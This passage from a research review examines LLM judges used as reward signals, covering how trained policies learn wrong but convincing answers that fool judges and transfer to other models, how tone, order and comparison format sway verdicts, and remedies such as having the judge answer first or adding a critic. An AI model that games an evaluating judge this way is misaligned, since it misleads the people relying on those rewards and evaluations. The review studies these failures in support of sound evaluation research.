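A second judge from outside the experiment helps only if it makes different mistakes. GPT-4.1 had no role in training, but the exploits fooled it too. OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, though, so the Arena-Hard results don't show that the same outputs would fool another company's model.

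### Wrong answers that convince other judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested transfer between developers' models on school mathematics, where the correct answers are known. Qwen3-4B wrote solutions, judged them itself without a reference answer, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by having it answer without extended reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou used correctness as the reward instead, the gap between acceptance and correctness didn't grow.

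Zhou then showed the answers to other judges. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers each accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |

The exploits transferred to every judge, though much less to Llama. Even when Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all had to accept an answer, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 44 to 65 per cent, averaged over three runs.

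The size of such a gap depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is its accuracy, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and N the share of correct answers it rejects, the judge overstates accuracy by

(1 − a)F − aN

The judge can overstate a policy's accuracy, a, by at most 1 − a. If accuracy is 20 per cent, the gap can be as large as 80 points. When Zhou let the policy reason, its accuracy was 84 per cent and the gap was only about 9 points. Severe results from a weak policy may therefore exaggerate the problem for a policy that usually answers correctly.

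Transfer was much weaker in Wang's experiments. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen2.5 judges and showed them to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Answers learned against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge hardly transferred, with h at 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. For answers learned against the two larger judges, h ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, although some of the answers learned against the largest judge were correct and the answer checker had misread them. Training against a better judge may produce exploits that fool more judges. That would fit the Meta and Yale results, where only the policies trained against distilled reasoning judges fooled the gold judge, but neither study tested this directly.

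Judges also share mistakes on answers that nobody has optimised against them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, that makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and two such judges equivalent to 1.44. When the models picked the better of two answers, nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones, so comparing answers didn't make their errors more independent. Kohli didn't train a policy, and one that learns to exploit shared errors could make a panel even less informative.

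### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy was to have the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the policy's. On a sample of 128 questions, a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72 per cent of the hacked policy's wrong answers. When the judge had to write its own answer first, it accepted 1.2 per cent, even though it could see the policy's answer. A stricter version, which hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem, kept the gap from growing when used as the training reward.

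Having the judge write its own answer works well when answers can be matched exactly and the judge can solve the problem, but it is less reliable for open-ended requests. Arena-Hard's prompt for difficult questions already has GPT-4.1 write its own answer before comparing the other two. In the published example of the pairwise exploit, GPT-4.1's answer followed requirements that the policy had invented, and GPT-4.1 then rejected the baseline's answer for ignoring them. Having the judge write its answer before it sees the other two would keep such requirements out of its answer, though they could still affect the comparison.

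Another approach gives the judge a critic instead of a competing answer. In a pairwise comparison, the judge may see a better second answer but isn't told what is wrong with the first. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to argue that solutions were wrong. A weaker Gemini model judged the exchange. Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent, then fell while the reward rose. Adding the critic raised the peak to 74.7 per cent, and accuracy held up much better as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent.

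The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words to keep the judge useful.

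## How irrelevant features sway scores and comparisons

Training a policy against each kind of judge takes a lot of computation, so many researchers test judges on fixed answers instead. They change an irrelevant feature of an answer, such as its tone, and see whether the verdict changes. In the most direct comparison of this kind, judges that scored answers were much harder to sway than judges that compared them.

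### Rewriting the rejected answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions answered by six older chatbots. A judge first chose between two answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the rejected answer to be more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, with instructions to keep its facts and mistakes. The judge assessed the pair again, and the researchers counted a flip if it now chose the rewritten answer.

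They ran the test in both formats with four open models. The pairwise judge judged each pair in both orders and could pick either answer or declare a tie. The pointwise judge scored each answer from 1 to 7. The table gives the share of preferences that flipped, averaged over the three kinds of rewriting.

| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
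| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Overall, about 35 per cent of preferences flipped under pairwise judging and 9 per cent under scoring. The kind of rewriting made almost no difference to these averages, and the larger judges were no more robust than the smaller ones.

One weakness of this test is that o3-mini is a much better writer than the six chatbots, so some rewritten answers may really have been better. Tripathi and colleagues don't report a control in which o3-mini rewrote answers in a neutral style.

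Their second test avoids this problem. It uses 400 prompts that each include three formatting instructions, such as a number of paragraphs or a list of required keywords. A program can check whether an answer follows them, and the judges had to consider only that. When both answers followed all three instructions and differed only in style, the right verdict was a tie. Pointwise judges gave the two answers the same score 84.6 to 93.2 per cent of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie only 2.4 to 7.3 per cent of the time, although their prompt allowed it.

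### Is a coarse score robust or just insensitive?

A judge that gave every answer a 5 would do perfectly on both tests but be useless for training. Distractors have little effect on scores that rarely change, but such scores may also fail to reflect real differences between answers.

The first test also favours coarse scores because it doesn't count a tie as a flip. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the seven possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. Such averages are almost never identical (Tang and colleagues found one tie in 240 pairs), so the high rate of ties suggests that Tripathi and colleagues rounded theirs. Suppose a judge would rate the rejected answer 5.4 and the preferred one 5.6, and the rewrite raises the rejected answer to 5.7. A pairwise judge with the same opinions would now prefer the rewritten answer, but the rounded scores only go from 5 against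 6 to a tie at 6. With whole-number scores, the rejected answer starts at least one point behind, so it must gain at least two points to produce a flip.

A third test shows that this explanation is incomplete. Tripathi and colleagues wrote answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions, made them more assertive, and paired each with a plain answer that followed all three. Before the change in tone, pairwise and pointwise judging both usually identified the better answer. Afterwards, pairwise accuracy fell sharply when the faulty answer broke one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same. The pointwise scores therefore reflected real faults. But a fault like a missing keyword is easy to spot in a single answer, so seeing a second answer helps least here.

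The researchers then tried to manipulate a leaderboard by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. Those chatbots rose much further under pairwise judging than under scoring. However, the paper lists GPT-4 among the three that scoring ranked lowest, below the far weaker Alpaca-13B. Unless this is an error in the paper, scoring produced a stable ranking that was badly wrong.

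*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that scoring handles deceptive answers better than comparison does. It uses ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar. In each adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks more impressive but doesn't follow it. The table gives each judge's percentage agreement with human labels.

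| Judge | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 61 | 52 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 67 | 78 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 69 | 88 | 86 |

Comparison did better than scoring on every ordinary set but worse on every adversarial one. Ties can't explain scoring's advantage on the adversarial pairs, because the researchers used probability-weighted scores there. They used raw scores on the ordinary pairs, which probably produced more ties and made scoring look worse than it would have with weighted scores.

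Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer and then chosen it anyway. They therefore tried having the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them. This raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36 to 54 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68 to 78 per cent for GPT-4o mini, but made little difference on the ordinary pairs. It also had little effect on GPT-4o, which had only a two-point gap to close.

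Judges released since then may be harder to distract, at least with length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench pairs and measured a bias towards longer answers of less than 0.011 in all of them. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), frontier judges were close to neutral about extra elaboration, while several smaller or older ones favoured it. Obvious padding lowered an answer's chances, so the bias was towards apparent substance rather than length itself. The direction of length bias also varied between judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026), where Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers and Claude favoured shorter ones. Other distractors have been more persistent, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that even strong judges remain susceptible to several of the 12 biases it covers.

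### Differences that scores miss

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that coarse scoring can produce many ties. GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs, it gave both answers the same score 59.8 per cent of the time. When it compared the same answers side by side, it called a tie only 3.9 per cent of the time.

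Tripathi and colleagues built pairs for which a tie was correct, but in Landesberg's data many ties hid a real difference. GPT-5 gave equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels favoured one. Pairwise judging reached a decision on 97.9 per cent of these pairs and was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy rose from 66.3 per cent for pairs with close labels to 94.1 per cent for pairs whose labels were far apart. A pointwise judge that scores answers as GPT-5 did here would often give GRPO no signal favouring the better one.

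The benefit didn't carry over when the judge had to find the best of four answers, a harder task that is closer to what GRPO requires than choosing between two. Landesberg measured how much of the possible gain over a random choice each method captured. GPT-4.1 mini captured 26.2 per cent by scoring and 12.3 per cent by comparing all six pairs. For GPT-5, the figures were 79.8 and 68.6 per cent. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

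Averaging repeated scores or training the judge can also break ties. When Landesberg averaged five scores, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99 to 29 per cent. Accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent, so most of the new distinctions evidently carried little information. Training worked better. Bai and colleagues started with a model that gave equal scores to 40.9 per cent of the image pairs in one benchmark and 56.6 per cent in another. Training it as a pointwise judge cut those shares to 12.2 and 20.7 per cent and raised accuracy, with half credit for ties, by 14 and 10 points. Finer scores might also respond more to distractors, but neither study tested this.

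Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, report a much larger advantage for comparison. Their system writes many solutions to a programming problem, has the same model compare them in pairs, and uses the resulting criticisms to write better ones. To test the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, they collected 500 pairs of programs in which one passed a hidden set of tests and the other failed. The judge was right 86.2 per cent of the time when it compared the two programs directly and 59.2 per cent of the time when it scored each one separately.

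Most of that gap comes from the scoring rule. The pointwise judge could only label each program correct or incorrect, and the researchers counted a pair as right only if both labels were right. The judge accepted 96.4 per cent of the correct programs but rejected just 62.2 per cent of the faulty ones, so it often accepted both programs in a pair. These figures imply that about 40 per cent of pairs were ties. If each tie received half credit, the average result of a random choice, the pointwise score would be about 79 per cent and the gap would shrink from 27 points to about 7. Half credit might also raise the pairwise judge's score slightly, since it could declare ties too.

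The two methods were also close when they chose from the same programs. On the 64 hardest problems, before any rewriting, pointwise judging with 14 yes-or-no verdicts per program chose correctly 26 per cent of the time, and pairwise judging 23 per cent. The advantage of pairwise judging at that stage was that it used 40 judge calls per problem instead of 280. After both systems had revised their programs, the pairwise one reached 50 per cent and the pointwise one 41.

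### The order of the answers

A pairwise judge can also be swayed by which answer it reads first. Bai and colleagues measured this by showing three vision-language models the same pairs of images in both orders. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two, because a judge that contradicts itself on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair counts as half right in its average.

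| Judge | Verdict changes with order | Average accuracy | Accuracy on consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 51.4% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.1% | 62.0% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25.5% | 65.8% | 71% |

Qwen3-VL-8B was as accurate as the much larger model on pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders. It did worse overall because its verdict depended on the order more often. Bai and colleagues trained with pointwise rewards partly because contradictory verdicts would give the policy contradictory feedback, and partly because comparing every pair would take more computation.

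Large judges also show order effects, particularly when the answers are long. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the answer in the same position even after the two answers were swapped for 55.6 per cent of pairs in one dataset. GPT-4o mini did so for 78.7 per cent of pairs in another.

The usual correction is to ask the judge in both orders, as *ReinDriveGen* did, and average the results. If a judge picks A with probability 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.6 and A wins. If the judge returns only verdicts, without probabilities, every contradictory pair becomes a tie. Qwen3-VL-8B would then tie on 44 per cent of pairs and lose much of the decisiveness that makes comparison attractive.

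Swapping the order of the answers doesn't always help. In *Judging the Judges*, it lowered accuracy on adversarial pairs by 6.5 to 11.1 points for three models. It also can't remove the effect of an assertive tone, because the tone stays with the answer in either position. Tripathi and colleagues' 35 per cent figure already combines both orders.

The main difference between the two biases for reward hacking is that a policy can learn to write assertively but can't choose to be shown first. If the training program randomises the order, position adds noise that tends to average out over many updates. If the policy's output always comes second, after a fixed reference, every output gets roughly the same bonus or handicap, and GRPO largely cancels it by subtracting the group's mean.

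Some of a pairwise judge's inconsistency is also random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same good answers 50 times, in random order. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts went against the majority. The models' own scores for the two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, so they were often choosing between answers they rated almost equally. The study covers only 29 tasks, but *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly argues that inconsistency depends on how close the two answers are, and that the inconsistent verdicts are often the ones that matter least for recovering the overall ranking.

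*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a judge's score can also depend on the order in which a rubric lists the possible scores. If the rubric stays the same, that order should affect all outputs in a group in much the same way.

### Circular preferences

Even a judge that follows a simple, consistent rule can produce the circular verdicts described earlier. For example, a judge might pick the longer of two answers when their lengths differ by more than 150 words, and the more accurate one otherwise.

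| Answer | Correct facts | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 100 words |
| B | 8 | 200 words |
| C | 7 | 300 words |

A judge compares answers A, B and C in pairs. It prefers A to B and B to C because the lengths in each pair are close enough that it chooses the more accurate answer. But it prefers C to A because C is 200 words longer. Each answer wins one of its two comparisons, so all three have the same win rate even though A is the most accurate.

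Methods that compare every output with one reference have a different problem, which is that the choice of reference can change what the policy learns. If A is the reference, C wins and B loses, so the policy would learn to write longer, less accurate answers. If B is the reference, A wins and C loses, so it would learn to write shorter, more accurate ones.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often judges contradict themselves in this way. They had a judge compare answers from three chatbots to each of several hundred instructions. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent for 4.0 per cent of instructions when the chatbots differed clearly in quality and 8.5 per cent when they were similar. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the rate was 21 to 23 per cent in every case, close to the 25 per cent expected if it had chosen each winner at random.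 In GRPO, all the outputs in a group come from the same policy, so GPT-4 Turbo's 8.5 per cent is probably the more relevant rate. Showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced the inconsistency for stronger judges but didn't eliminate it.

A judge can become more accurate but less consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that pairwise judges were more accurate when they reasoned before giving a verdict, but their preferences were also circular more often.

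Listwise judges can't produce a cycle within a single ranking, but how they order two answers can depend on which other answers are in the list. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with another answer, D. The order of A and B reversed in 10.5 per cent of cases with the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1 per cent with the 70-billion-parameter one. When the replaced answer came first in the list, the rates were 17.0 and 13.5 per cent. During training, this would make an output's reward depend partly on which other outputs the policy generated for the same prompt.

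### A fixed test and a policy that keeps searching

If a simple rewrite can fool a judge, a policy that sometimes writes that way will be rewarded for it. Static tests are good at finding such weaknesses before training begins, but it is harder to predict whether a policy will exploit them. In two of the eight runs in which Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a bias, the policy never exploited it.

A flip rate is also a poor guide to how far a habit will spread. Suppose 1 per cent of a policy's answers are assertive and each update multiplies the odds of an assertive answer by 1.02. After 300 updates, those odds have grown 380-fold and 79 per cent of answers are assertive. If the factor were 1.005, the share would be only about 4 per cent. A judge that is harder to distract could therefore delay a hack until after training has ended, but nobody has measured how a judge's flip rate relates to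 this factor.

Scores that rarely move aren't necessarily safe in GRPO either. If eight equally good answers would all score 5 but an assertive tone raises one of them to 6, GRPO reinforces that answer as strongly as it would if a pairwise judge always preferred it and split the other comparisons evenly. The only difference may be that the pointwise judge makes this mistake less often.

Static tests also cover only the weaknesses that researchers thought to include. Tripathi and colleagues tested three styles, applying each once, whereas a policy tries many thousands of answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. The policy that invented requirements to make its competitor look bad had found a weakness specific to comparison, which a test of tone and length would not have revealed. A judge's accuracy on fixed pairs also does not reliably predict how well it will train a policy,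 since in Writing-Zero the less accurate judge trained the better policy.

*OpenDeepThink* comes a little closer to this kind of pressure because it repeatedly selects and rewrites answers, although it doesn't train the model. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, two rounds raised accuracy in mathematics from 56 to 61 per cent. Accuracy fell from 75 to 50 per cent in the humanities and social sciences, and from 70 to 40 per cent in a mixed category. Those groups contain only 8 and 10 questions, so the falls amount to two and three questions respectively. Zhou and colleagues suggest that repeated selection amplifies the judge's errors where it can't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Neither Landesberg nor Tripathi and colleagues trained a policy, and Landesberg leaves repeated optimisation to future work. Repeating their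 tests on answers from successive training checkpoints would show whether a judge's resistance lasts as the policy changes.
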